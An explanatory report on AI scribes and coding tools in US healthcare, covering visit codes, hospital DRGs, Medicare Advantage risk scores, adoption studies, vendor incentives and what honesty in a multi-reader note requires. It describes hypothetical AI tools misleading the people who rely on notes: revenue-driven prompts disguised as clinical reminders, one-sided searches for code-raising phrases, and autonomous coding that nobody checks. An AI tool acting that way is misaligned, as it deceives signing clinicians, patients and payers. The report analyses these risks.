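# AI-generated clinical notes that serve both patient care and insurance payment

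## How did one medical note come to serve both care and payment?

A clinical note is the record that a doctor, nurse practitioner or other clinician makes of an encounter with a patient. It covers why the patient came, what the history and examination showed, what the clinician thinks is wrong and what should happen next. In the United States it also supports the bill. Clinicians used to write or dictate these notes themselves, but software now drafts many of them. An ambient scribe records the conversation in the consulting room and drafts a note for the clinician to review and sign. A coding tool reads the note, or the whole chart, and suggests or assigns the billing codes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) report in *Policy brief* that many large health systems have moved ambient scribes from pilots into routine use.

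Clinicians first kept notes to remember the details of earlier visits. Specialists, night-shift doctors and nurses also use them when they take over a patient's care, for example to find out why a colleague stopped a drug. Notes are also legal records, and in a malpractice suit they are often the best evidence of what the clinician knew and did. Patients read them too, and since April 2021 federal rules have required health systems to give patients prompt, free electronic access to most notes.

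Insurers came to rely on the same note clinicians use for care because they are not present at the visit and have few other ways to check what they are paying for. *Evaluation and Management Services* (2026), a billing booklet from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, presents good documentation as necessary for both good care and correct payment. The record should help the clinician plan treatment and follow the patient over time. Medicare's contractors may also ask for the record to check where the service took place, whether the patient needed it, and whether the clinician reported it correctly.

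The patient, clinician, health system and insurer are all principals of the software that drafts such a note, meaning that it acts on their behalf or they rely on its output. Each reads the note for different information. If it says "type 2 diabetes, not at goal," the next doctor sees a reason to change a dose. The patient may take it as criticism, or may be learning it for the first time. The billing office sees a problem complex enough to justify a higher payment for the visit, and a private Medicare plan sees a diagnosis that raises its income next year.

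Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, did much to make payment depend on the medical record, and private insurers copied many of its methods. In 1983, Medicare began paying hospitals a fixed sum per admission based on diagnosis. In 1992, it began paying doctors under a national fee schedule. From 2004, it adjusted its payments to private plans using diagnoses from doctors' offices as well as hospitals. The wording of a note now affects all three kinds of payment.

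### Office visits

A clinician bills an office visit with an evaluation and management (E/M) code, which gives the visit level. Codes 99202 to 99205 are for new patients, whom neither the clinician nor a colleague of the same specialty in the same group has seen in the past three years. Codes 99211 to 99215 are for everyone else. All of these codes belong to CPT, the code set that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains.

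Until the end of 2020, a visit's billing level depended heavily on how many items of history and physical examination the note contained, which auditors counted as bullets. A review of ten organ systems could support a higher-level code than a review of two, even if the other eight had nothing to do with the patient's sore knee. The AMA's *CPT® E/M Overview* attributes the growth of note bloat (text that adds length without helping the next reader care for the patient) to this check-box rule and the spread of electronic records.

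*Outpatient E/M Coding Simplified* (Weida and Weida, 2022) describes a blunter reform that CMS adopted first. Its November 2018 rule would have merged levels 2 to 4 into one blended payment for new patients and another for established patients, starting in 2021. Codes 99212, 99213 and 99214 would all have paid the same, so a doctor's note could not have affected payment by changing which of the three was billed. The AMA convened a workgroup to draft an alternative, which CMS accepted in November 2019. The separate levels remained, with a new test for distinguishing them and higher values for most. The reform ended the counting, but payment still depends on what the clinician writes.

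Since January 2021, clinicians have chosen the billing level by medical decision-making or by total time on the day of the visit. CMS extended this approach to most other kinds of visit in 2023. Clinicians still take the history and do the examination that the case calls for, but neither affects the level. Officially, the length of the note doesn't affect it either. CMS tells clinicians not to use the volume of documentation to pick a code, and it will not pay for a higher level when a lower one fits the patient's needs.

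Decision-making has three components: the problems the clinician addresses, the data the clinician orders or reviews, and the risk involved in managing the patient. Each component has four levels, and a visit reaches a level when two of the three components do. One stable chronic illness or one uncomplicated acute illness is a low-complexity problem. Two stable chronic illnesses count as moderate complexity, as does a single chronic illness that is getting worse or is not at its treatment target. For data, two items (a test ordered, a result reviewed, an outside note read) meet the low level and three meet the moderate level. Managing a prescription drug counts as moderate risk, even if the clinician only renews a drug the patient already takes. The high level requires something like a severe flare of heart failure that sends the patient to the hospital.

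When billing by time instead, the clinician adds up every minute they spent on the patient that day, including reading results beforehand and writing the note afterward, and records the total. Minutes that nurses and assistants spend do not count.

Medicare weights each code in relative value units (RVUs) and multiplies them by a dollar conversion factor to get the price. The conversion factor for 2026 is $33.40, according to CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026). The national prices below come from the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Comparison 2025 vs 2026 Office Based Medicare Payments* (2026), which tabulates CMS data. They don't include adjustments for local costs.

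| Code | Patient | Decision-making | Minutes | RVUs | Medicare price, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99202 | New | Straightforward | 15–29 | 2.25 | $75.15 |
| 99203 | New | Low | 30–44 | 3.52 | $117.57 |
| 99204 | New | Moderate | 45–59 | 5.31 | $177.36 |
| 99205 | New | High | 60–74 | 7.09 | $236.81 |
| 99212 | Established | Straightforward | 10–19 | 1.78 | $59.45 |
| 99213 | Established | Low | 20–29 | 2.85 | $95.19 |
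| 99214 | Established | Moderate | 30–39 | 4.06 | $135.61 |
| 99215 | Established | High | 40–54 | 5.76 | $192.39 |

The step from 99213 to 99214 matters most in what follows. It raises the payment by $40.42, or 42 percent. Blake (2026) reports in *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* that the conversion factor for most doctors falls to $32.63 on January 1, 2027. With unchanged RVUs, that would reduce the step to $39.48.

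A visit qualifies for 99214 rather than 99213 when at least two of the three components are moderate. Weida and Weida give a sinus infection treated with an antibiotic as a typical 99213. The prescription makes the risk moderate, but the illness is simple and there are no data to review, so the other two components stay below moderate. Their typical 99214 is a follow-up visit for well-controlled hypertension and diabetes. Two stable chronic illnesses make the problems moderate, and managing the prescriptions makes the risk moderate.

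Without the diabetes, the second note would describe one stable illness, which counts as a low-complexity problem. The prescription alone does not support the higher code, so the visit would drop to 99213 unless the clinician also reviewed three items of data. The line about diabetes in the assessment therefore adds about $40 to the payment. For a clinician who faces that choice once every working day, the difference is roughly $8,900 over 220 days. Whether the line belongs in the note depends on whether the clinician dealt with the diabetes that day.

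### Hospital admissions

Medicare pays a hospital a single amount for each ordinary admission, rather than paying by the day or by the item. The amount depends on the diagnosis-related group (DRG), the category the case falls into at discharge. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) updates this payment system. The Healthcare Financial Management Association's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates* lists 768 DRGs from October 2026, four fewer than the year before.

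After the patient leaves the hospital, a human or software coder reads the notes and results and lists the principal diagnosis, the procedures, and the secondary diagnoses, which are conditions recorded in addition to the main reason for care. A grouping program uses that list to assign a DRG. Many DRGs have separate tiers for cases with no listed complication, cases with a complication or comorbidity (CC), and cases with a major complication or comorbidity (MCC). CMS publishes the lists of CCs and MCCs. One listed diagnosis is usually enough to move a case into a higher tier, and a second of the same rank does not raise it further.

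The higher tier pays more because patients with complications cost more to treat on average, but the hospital does not have to show that this patient did. Coding rules require a secondary diagnosis to have affected care during the stay, for instance by prompting a test, a treatment or closer monitoring, which leaves considerable room for interpretation.

Childbirth is a clear example, and *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) examines it using hospital claims. Heavy bleeding after delivery can lower a mother's hemoglobin until she is weak, dizzy or short of breath. The diagnosis, acute posthemorrhagic anemia (code D62), is on the CC list. But hemoglobin often falls somewhat after a birth, and coders are not allowed to infer the diagnosis from a lab value, so the clinician has to name it. Two mothers with the same blood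 count can therefore be assigned to different tiers because one doctor wrote "anemia due to blood loss" and the other didn't mention anemia.

Every DRG has a weight, and Medicare multiplies the weight by a base rate. The state health agency Kentucky CHFS reproduces the federal weights for fiscal 2026 in its own Medicaid pricing tables. The base rate for that year, according to IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary*, from the Illinois Health and Hospital Association, was $6,752.61 for operating costs plus $524.15 for capital, or $7,276.76 in all. Multiplying the two gives these payments for deliveries without sterilization:

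| Delivery | No listed complication | With a CC | With an MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaginal, weight | 0.6742 | 0.7540 | 1.0792 |
| Vaginal, payment | $4,906 | $5,487 | $7,853 |
| Cesarean, weight | 0.9588 | 1.1168 | 1.6495 |
| Cesarean, payment | $6,977 | $8,127 | $12,003 |

If D62 is the only listed complication, it adds $581 to Medicare's standard payment for a vaginal delivery and $1,150 to that for a cesarean, before adjustments for local wages and other features of the hospital. Medicare covers few births. Medicaid programs and commercial insurers that pay by DRG set their own base rates, so the same word in the chart adds a different amount depending on who is paying. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, Medicare's two base rates rose to $6,848.98 and $540.03.

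### Medicare Advantage

More than half of Medicare's beneficiaries are now in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private plans a monthly sum for each member, whether or not the member sees a doctor. If that sum were the same for everyone, a plan would do best by enrolling healthy people and avoiding sick ones. CMS therefore multiplies the sum by a risk score based largely on the member's recorded diagnoses.

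The score is an addition. It starts from a figure for the member's age, sex and a few other circumstances. CMS sorts thousands of diagnosis codes into hierarchical condition categories (HCCs), and many of these categories carry a weight that reflects how much extra such patients cost on average. If a member has at least one qualifying diagnosis in a category during the year, its weight goes into the total. Within a family of related conditions only the most severe counts. So, leaving aside some scaling that CMS applies to everyone:

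monthly payment = base rate × (demographic figure + sum of condition weights)

Diagnoses from one calendar year set the payment for the next, and the count restarts every January. A chronic disease that no clinician records this year drops out of next year's score, even if it is incurable and the patient takes three drugs for it. Plans therefore care whether clinicians record old conditions again each year, though a doctor who already knows the patient may learn very little from these entries.

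Suppose, using round numbers rather than CMS's actual weights, that the base rate is $1,000 a month. A woman's age and sex give her 0.45 and her heart failure adds 0.35, so her score is 0.80 and the plan receives $800 a month. At a visit in the spring, her doctor also records diabetes, which has a weight of 0.20. Her score rises to 1.00, and the next year the plan receives $1,000 a month, or $2,400 more over the year. If another doctor records the diabetes again in the fall, her score doesn't rise further.

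The extra money goes to the plan, and the clinician shares in it only if their contract says so, as Dai and colleagues point out. But if this woman's doctor is paid by the visit, the line about diabetes that raised her risk score could also raise the visit's billing code from 99213 to 99214. The plan would then pay the doctor perhaps $40 more for a visit that brings the plan $2,400.

### Coding too high and too low, before AI

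Coding intensity is a neutral term for how many codes a provider submits for a given amount of care and how highly those codes are paid. Upcoding is billing a higher level or more diagnoses than the facts of the case support, and undercoding is billing less than they support. The hypertension and diabetes visit could be miscoded either way. If the note lists diabetes as a problem addressed but the doctor never addressed it, billing 99214 is upcoding. If the doctor adjusted the diabetes treatment but wrote only about blood pressure, billing 99213 is undercoding.

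Under both definitions, whether a code counts as upcoding depends on the facts, and the note is only evidence of them. A code can match its note exactly and still be upcoding if the note describes work that nobody did. Writers do not always use the term this way. Dai and colleagues use "upcoding" for documenting additional diagnoses that raise a risk score and for billing a higher visit level based on documented complexity, and their definition does not require an error. Yet they also argue that such increases often reflect real details that clinicians used to leave out.

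Hospitals were coding stays at increasingly high severity well before language models read charts, when people still searched them by hand. The inspector general of the US health department examined Medicare stays from 2014 to 2019 and found a sustained shift toward billing at higher severity, with many of the cases vulnerable to inappropriate payment. Wennberg and colleagues cite this finding along with a cohort study in *JAMA Network Open* covering 2012 to 2016, which found that growth in DRGs with major complications or comorbidities went along with higher payments, without a matching increase in how sick patients were.

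Wennberg and colleagues analyze claims for Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, which pay such bills, so they have reason to stress this history, but their findings are hard to dismiss. The findings show that coding changed more than patients did. They don't show whether the earlier or the later coding was accurate, because the curve would look the same whether hospitals had learned to record real complications they used to miss or had begun to exaggerate. The phrase "vulnerable to inappropriate payment" is also a weaker claim than "wrong."

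CMS regularly audits claims for office and other E/M visits. *Evaluation & Management Services*, a CMS compliance page for clinicians, puts the improper payment rate at 10.3 percent for the 2024 reporting period, a projected $3.9 billion. Incorrect coding accounted for 49.1 percent of that amount, about $1.9 billion, and insufficient or missing documentation accounted for 47.2 percent. Where documentation was the problem, the patient may well have received the care, but the record did not prove it. The $3.9 billion does not measure upcoding alone, because CMS also counts underpayments as improper and this breakdown does not separate them from overpayments.

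The evidence on undercoding is weaker. Dai and colleagues say that busy clinicians commonly under-document care by leaving out longstanding conditions, understating how complex a decision was, or omitting the specific detail a code requires, but they give no rate. Who pays for audits probably explains part of this gap in the evidence, since an insurer has much more reason to look for money it should not have paid than for money nobody claimed.

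There is indirect evidence in the tools hospitals bought. Dai and colleagues note that long before ambient scribes, hospitals used prompts in the electronic record, such as Best Practice Advisories in Epic's software, to remind clinicians to add diagnoses for risk adjustment. These prompts can lead a doctor to record a real condition they forgot to write down, but they can also lead a doctor to add a doubtful one. Leaving out a real condition affects care as well as billing, because the doctor on the night shift will not find it in the note.

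## How do AI scribes and coding tools turn a conversation into a note and a bill?

In an invented example, a 68-year-old woman in a Medicare Advantage plan sees her regular doctor about type 2 diabetes, for which she takes metformin. Her hemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, is 7.6 percent, and their goal was less than 7. Her eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 57. It was 58 in the spring, and a healthy young adult's is usually above 90.

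The doctor tells her that her blood sugar is a little higher than they wanted and that her kidneys are working slightly below normal, about the same as last time. The doctor advises her to stay on the same dose of metformin, walk more, and stop taking ibuprofen for her knee because it can harm the kidneys. The doctor also reads a letter from her eye doctor, who found no damage, and orders an A1c test and a kidney panel to be done in three months. All of this, including the note, takes the doctor 31 minutes.

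### From the recording to the signed note

Commercial vendors rarely publish how their scribes work, but two organizations that built their own have. *Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scribe that Alberta Health Services, a Canadian provincial health system, adapted for its emergency physicians. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (Morse, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Included Health, an American telehealth company and the authors' employer.

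The clinician opens a session in an app and records the visit. Included Health requires the patient's consent first. The microphone picks up only what people say aloud, so if the doctor had looked at the kidney result without mentioning it, the transcript would not include it. Some clinicians change how they talk for this reason. In HFMA's *Coding-aware ambient AI gains traction for revenue integrity and compliance* (2026), a roundtable of health executives, the finance chief of a rural Montana hospital said clinicians willing to say more aloud spend much less time on documentation, while others find the change too disruptive.

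Speech recognition then turns the audio into text. Both organizations used versions of OpenAI's Whisper model. Morse and colleagues tested it on 32 recordings of mock consultations and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a human transcript. Whisper's rate was 26 percent, and it fell to 21 percent when the model was given a list of 200 common terms from such consultations. A dropped "um" counts as much as a wrong drug name, so the rate is a poor guide to how many of the errors matter.

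The software also has to work out who is speaking. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* evaluates Note Buddy, Singapore General Hospital's in-house scribe. Note Buddy identifies the speaker and the language word by word, because patients there may switch between English, Mandarin and Malay. If the woman says she is afraid her kidneys are failing and the software attributes the sentence to the doctor, the note can list kidney failure as a diagnosis.

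Next, a language model drafts the note from the transcript, following a template. Alberta's physicians could choose templates for a full visit, a narrative or a handover to another doctor, and 42 percent of them customized at least one. Included Health uses the common SOAP format: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician finds), assessment and plan. Its software sends GPT-4o three requests at once: one for the history of the present illness, one for vital signs and findings from the past six months' visits, and one for the assessment and plan. The software then sends each draft back to the model to verify, making six calls in all, and joins the results. The clinician writes the objective section without AI. Half of the notes are ready within 14.4 seconds.

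The template can affect the bill. A template that requires every problem, its status and its treatment goal will tend to produce "A1c 7.6 percent, not at goal." One that calls for a brief summary may produce "continue metformin." The model's access to other information also matters. The doctor said only that the kidneys were "about the same as last time," but a scribe with access to earlier results could add the spring reading, and two low readings at least three months apart allow a doctor to diagnose chronic kidney disease.

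The draft then has to get into the patient's record. Physicians in Alberta copy and paste it. Included Health built its scribe into its own record system, and the larger commercial products, such as Microsoft's DAX Copilot, send the draft directly to the record.

Finally, the clinician edits and signs the note. At Included Health, the history section averaged 1,215 characters in the drafts and 1,169 in the notes clinicians submitted, with very similar content. Morse and colleagues infer that clinicians mostly trimmed the drafts for concision, but clinicians who barely read them would also have left them nearly unchanged. In the HFMA discussion, the chief revenue officer of the Maryland health system MedStar said that doctors "may not read the summary thoroughly," though they will look at it before they sign. MedTech Dive reports that Epic, the largest seller of electronic health records to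 US hospitals, requires clinicians to review its scribe's drafts and tracks how many changes they make. A low count can mean that the draft was good or that the clinician didn't read it carefully.

### Where a true phrase changes the payment

Two scribes could draft different but true assessments of the woman's visit. A brief one might read: "Type 2 diabetes, continue metformin. Kidney function mildly reduced, avoid ibuprofen. A1c and kidney panel in three months." A more detailed one might read: "Type 2 diabetes with stage 3a chronic kidney disease. A1c 7.6 percent, not at goal. Continue metformin, stop ibuprofen. Reviewed eye doctor's letter. A1c and kidney panel in three months. Total time 31 minutes."

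A coder would probably choose 99213 from the spare note, because only the risk from managing the metformin reaches the moderate level. Any one phrase in the table would raise the visit level to 99214.

| Optional phrase | Why it is true | Why it supports 99214 |
|---|---|---|
| "Not at goal" | Her A1c is 7.6 percent and the target was below 7 | A chronic illness that misses its target is a moderate problem |
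| "Stage 3a chronic kidney disease" | Both eGFR readings fall between 45 and 59, months apart, and the doctor acted on them | With the diabetes, it makes two chronic illnesses |
| "Reviewed eye doctor's letter" | The doctor read it | It is a third item of data, after the two tests |
| "Total time 31 minutes" | The doctor spent that long on her that day | The range for 99214 starts at 30 minutes |

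The higher code pays about $40 more at Medicare's prices, though a Medicare Advantage plan's contract with the doctor may set a different amount. A scribe that reliably included just one of these phrases would capture the whole increase, because the others don't raise the visit level any further. "Continue metformin" also matters, because without the drug decision the risk might no longer be moderate, and then the problems and the data would both have to be moderate to support 99214.

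Billing by time can work against a practice that buys a scribe. If the software saves the doctor five minutes of writing, the total falls to 26 minutes, which supports only code 99213. The practice then has more reason to bill by medical decision-making, where the wording of the note matters more.

The phrase about kidney disease also changes the ICD-10 diagnosis codes. A coder would probably give the sparser note E11.9, for type 2 diabetes without complications, plus a code for an abnormal kidney test. The fuller note supports E11.22, for type 2 diabetes with diabetic kidney disease, and N18.31, for stage 3a chronic kidney disease. The doctor does not have to write that the diabetes caused the kidney disease, because US coding rules tell coders to presume the link unless the clinician documents another cause.

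In the risk model CMS used for 2026 payments, diabetes has the same weight with or without a chronic complication, but stage 3 kidney disease adds its own weight. The kidney diagnosis would therefore raise the plan's income the following year. The next doctor to read it would also know to check drug doses against her kidney function. The woman, who heard "slightly below normal" during the visit, might be alarmed to read "chronic kidney disease" at home.

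Once someone has chosen the codes, the billing office sends them to the insurer on a claim. The insurer normally bases payment on the codes and sees the note only if it asks for the record.

### Four kinds of product

A plain scribe, such as Berta, writes only the note. The clinician or a coder chooses the codes afterward, and if the signed note reads "kidney function mildly reduced," they have to code from that wording. This can be a weakness for billing. One clinician quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* valued DAX Copilot for taking notes but said it could not produce a final note fit for billing.

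A coding-aware scribe takes billing rules into account while it drafts, or prompts the clinician for missing details. After this visit, it might prompt the doctor to note whether the diabetes is at goal, or whether they consider the kidney result a chronic disease. KLAS, a firm that rates health software, warns that "coding-naive" tools expose health systems to denied claims, audits and rework, according to the HFMA article. Raemarie Jimenez of the coders' association AAPC argued in the same discussion that without prompts "you're just relying on the provider to remember everything they need to capture." She has a point, since every phrase in the table is true and a busy doctor could forget any of them. But the article's sponsor, Ambience Healthcare, sells a coding-aware scribe. And a tool that prompts only for missing details will correct undercoding but not upcoding.

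Another kind of tool works without a conversation, by searching the whole chart for conditions that no one has listed. In this woman's chart, it could find the two eGFR readings and suggest kidney disease before she arrived, or suggest heart failure because of an old scan that nobody mentioned at the visit. Epic advertises a feature of this type for risk adjustment, and promises coding that will "neither overstate nor understate" the patient's condition. These tools' suggestions are harder to check than a scribe's, because the recording of the visit may contain nothing about them.

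Autonomous coding assigns the codes and sends them on without a human coder. It removes the person who might have asked the doctor whether "mildly reduced" meant chronic kidney disease, so a difference in wording can affect the claim without anyone checking it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*, Epic planned to start with emergency and radiology visits. Epic also reports that more than 200 organizations use Penny, its AI tool for billing and operations, to automate coding of professional services, and that many of them have seen coding-related denials fall by more than 20 percent. "Automate" here can mean either filling in a code for someone to approve or sending a claim that no one has looked at.

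Vendors increasingly sell several of these functions together. In August 2026, Oracle (2026) added automated coding for outpatient visits and chart review to its AI product, which already drafted notes. When one company's software writes the note and derives the codes from it, agreement between the note and the codes is weak evidence that either is right.

### Why health systems buy them

Health systems first bought scribes mainly to reduce clinicians' paperwork, and randomized trials provide some evidence that they do. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to usual care for two months. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time writing notes than the usual-care group (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2 percent). The change with DAX was 1.7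 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which probably diluted the effect.

Scores on burnout and workload surveys improved with both products. Task load, on a scale from 0 to 400, fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla, though the interval for Nabla just included zero. These were secondary outcomes, and Lukac and colleagues call for larger trials to confirm them. Within days, Nabla was advertising the trial in a press release, *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025).

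Clinicians used their scribe more in a trial at the University of Wisconsin, where the typical clinician used it for 71 percent of notes. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, gave 66 clinicians access to Abridge, another commercial scribe, in week 1, 7 or 13, and compared those who had it with those still waiting. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) summarizes the results as a 20 percent reduction in burnout, 21 fewer minutes a day on notes and 30 fewer minutes of work outside working hours.

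The estimate of time saved on after-hours work is not robust. When Afshar and Baumann excluded the top 3 percent of observations to deal with artifacts from how they had standardized workdays, the saving fell to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The time saved on notes was still about 20 minutes.

In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 clinicians try two scribes in random order. Burnout scores fell with both, while after-hours work hardly changed. Because every participant had a scribe, the trial is better evidence of which product clinicians prefer than of whether either one reduces burnout. In all of these studies, clinicians also rated their own burnout knowing they had the new tool.

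Rotenstein and colleagues found similar time savings in a much larger, non-randomized study of more than 1,800 scribe users and 6,770 other clinicians at five US institutions. Mass General Brigham, which co-led the study, reports in *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation and saw half a patient more per week, with no significant difference in after-hours work. The senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, considers the time savings too small to fully explain the fall in burnout seen in other studies. Clinicians told the Wisconsin team that they could pay more attention to the patient and had less to hold in their heads, which is a plausible alternative explanation.

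The extra visits brought in $167 a month per clinician. Commercial scribes cost from $99 to more than $600 per physician per month, according to Vaid and colleagues, so the extra visits would cover a cheap subscription but not an expensive one. Some health systems can also save money by using fewer human scribes. At the University of Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million, or roughly $20,000 for each clinician who stopped using one. A system that never paid for human scribes can't make this saving, so higher billing is the obvious way to cover the cost.

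### How vendors price and advertise

Drafting a note has become cheap. Alberta's scribe cost less than $30 per physician per month in computing and storage, excluding the staff who build and maintain it. Doximity, an online network for doctors, offers its scribe for free. Dai and colleagues argue that vendors therefore have to compete on what their software does with the transcript, especially on how well the note supports higher-paying billing codes and fuller lists of diagnoses.

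Vendors used to advertise mainly that their tools saved doctors time, but they now promote financial benefits too. When Ambience announced new funding in July 2025, it said its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance," meaning billing and collection. Abridge advertises an 11 percent rise in physicians' relative value units (RVUs), which help determine payment, at one Virginia health system. Attributing such a rise to the software requires a comparison group.

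Pennic (2026), in *Ambience Healthcare Launches The Ambience Standard*, reports that Ambience offered in August 2026 to tie its fees to meeting targets agreed with each health system, including documentation time, coding accuracy and margin improvement. The company will also place its own clinicians, engineers and "value attainment specialists" inside the health system.

This protects the buyer from paying for software that doctors abandon. But the targets can conflict. An accurate tool would sometimes lower a code, which would help meet the accuracy target but make the margin target harder to meet. The vendor's behavior will depend on how much money is tied to each target and on who decides what counts as accurate.

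Finance staff already have a say in some large deployments. Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Ambience, describe the Cleveland Clinic's use of the company's scribe in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*. A revenue-cycle management group helped choose and evaluate the measures of the scribe's value. The contract also set milestones for the number of clinicians brought on board. After more than a year, over 4,800 clinicians had used the scribe in more than 3.5 million encounters.

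### How many clinicians and hospitals use them

The best national figures come from a 2025 American Hospital Association survey. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) weights answers from 2,203 hospitals to represent the country. It estimates that 73 percent of hospitals used ambient documentation and 45 percent used AI to generate or suggest billing codes from the chart. The share using any generative AI rose from 32 percent in 2024 to 77 percent in 2025.

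A hospital counts as a user even if only a few of its doctors use the tool, and surveys of doctors give lower numbers. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28 percent of physicians said they used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21 percent in 2024. Clinicians with access to a scribe may not use it at most visits. In the five-institution study, only 32 percent of users turned it on for more than half of their visits. At Included Health, clinicians used it for nearly 70 percent of virtual primary care visits within three months, but for only about 10 percent of therapy and psychiatry visits.

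For-profit hospitals have been less likely than nonprofit ones to adopt ambient scribes, although they might be expected to lead if revenue were the main reason to buy. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) examined hospitals that use Epic's records and found that 62.6 percent belonged to health systems that had adopted an ambient scribe or were installing one by June 2025. After adjustment for size, finances and other characteristics, the figure was 70.2 percent among nonprofit hospitals and 28.8 percent among for-profit ones. For-profit owners may have been less willing to pay up front while the return was uncertain.

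These counts predate Epic's own scribe, released in February 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption* puts Epic's share of the hospital market at 42 percent, so many hospitals can now get a scribe and a coding tool from their existing records vendor.

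## What would it take for one note to be honest to every party that relies on it?

The woman with diabetes in the earlier example wants her next doctor to know about her kidneys, but she would rather not find a frightening label in her record or get a bigger bill. Naming the kidney disease in her note serves the first wish but goes against the other two. If she had original Medicare with no supplementary insurance and had already met her deductible, she would owe 20 percent of the price, so a change from billing code 99213 to 99214 would cost her about $8.

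Her doctor wants a note that is quick to check, helps colleagues and supports payment. Payment seems to matter a good deal. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analyzes clinicians' comments. Several clinicians doubted that AI scribes let them see more patients, while many valued the help with completeness, coding and the wording that payment rules require.

The health system wants revenue that will survive an audit. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI Enabled Scribing* calls it economically rational to maximize reimbursement by legitimate means, which is hard to dispute. But one person interviewed for TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* said patients will see higher bills without necessarily getting more or better care, and that much depends on how the tools are tuned.

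A commercial insurer that pays by the visit wants lower codes. A Medicare Advantage plan wants a low visit level, because it pays for the visit, and a long list of diagnoses, because they increase the payments it receives. The government then loses money when a diagnosis is exaggerated. Dai and colleagues point out that taxpayers fund the higher plan payments until CMS adjusts its formulas. In commercial insurance, employers and workers pay through premiums and, like the taxpayers, will never read the note.

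The parties agree about most of what a note contains, since nobody gains from a wrong allergy or a missing drug. They disagree about the few lines that determine payment, many of which are optional or open to judgment.

### Three ways a note can be dishonest

The American Medical Association's ethical principles tell physicians to "be honest in all professional interactions." *The Forgotten Shield* (2026) gave this wording to one AI model to use in judging other models' answers. The AMA principle doesn't specify how to be honest in a single document with several readers. A usable standard has to rule out false statements, misleading emphasis or omission, and hidden purposes behind the software's suggestions.

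False statements are the simplest case. "Lungs clear" is false if nobody listened to the lungs, whoever reads it.

How the reader will use a note determines what it should emphasize and what it can leave out. Suppose an old scan showed weak heart function and a newer one was normal. A note that mentions only the old scan has no false statements, but it could lead the next doctor to treat heart failure and the government to pay for it.

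It is harder to say whether a scribe misleads an insurer by including every true phrase that supports a higher code. Payment depends on whether the visit met certain conditions, so a single note that accurately shows it did seems honest. But if a tool always searches for phrases that qualify a visit for 99214 and never for facts that disqualify it, the notes taken together lean toward higher payment, even though each one may be true.

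The third kind of dishonesty misleads the clinician who signs the note. A prompt reading "consider heart failure" looks like medical advice. If the software chose it because heart failure raises the risk score, the clinician may give it more weight than it deserves. A billing prompt that is labeled as one is not dishonest. A useful check is whether the same prompt would appear if the diagnosis paid nothing.

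| Party | Relies on the note to | Example of dishonesty toward that party |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Understand her condition and check what happened | A line recording her consent when nobody asked her |
| Next clinician | Choose treatment | A disproved diagnosis in the list of current problems |
| Signing clinician | Stand behind the words as their own | A billing prompt that looks like a clinical reminder |
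| Health system | Bill correctly and defend the bill | A draft that conceals which statements have no basis in the recording |
| Insurer or government | Check that it is paying for care the patient received | "Diabetes addressed" when the doctor only saw it on a list |

### One message to two audiences

The economics paper *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes when a speaker will tell the truth if they can make claims without effort or penalty and listeners can't verify them. The speaker knows which of two states of the world is true, and two listeners who don't know must each choose an action. The speaker cares about both actions, and may want one listener to know the truth and the other to believe something false.

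Let *v* be what the speaker gains when the first listener learns the truth rather than being misled, and *w* the same for the second listener. Either can be negative, and each can differ between the two states. The speaker can be credible to the first listener in private only if *v* is positive in both states, and to the second only if *w* is. When both listeners hear the same claim in public, honesty requires only that *v* + *w* is at least zero in each state, so a strong reason to be honest with one listener can outweigh a weaker reason to deceive the other.

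In the earlier example, a chart-searching tool might suggest heart failure because of an old scan. If the woman has heart failure, her medical practice gains by telling both the next clinician and the payer. If she doesn't, and the practice records it anyway, the practice gains *g* from the payer but loses *c* because the note misleads her later care. It therefore has an incentive of *c* to be honest with the next clinician and an incentive of *g* to mislead the payer. Since both rely on the same note, the note stays truthful if the practice would lose at least as much from misled care as it would gain from the payer (*c* − *g* ≥ 0).

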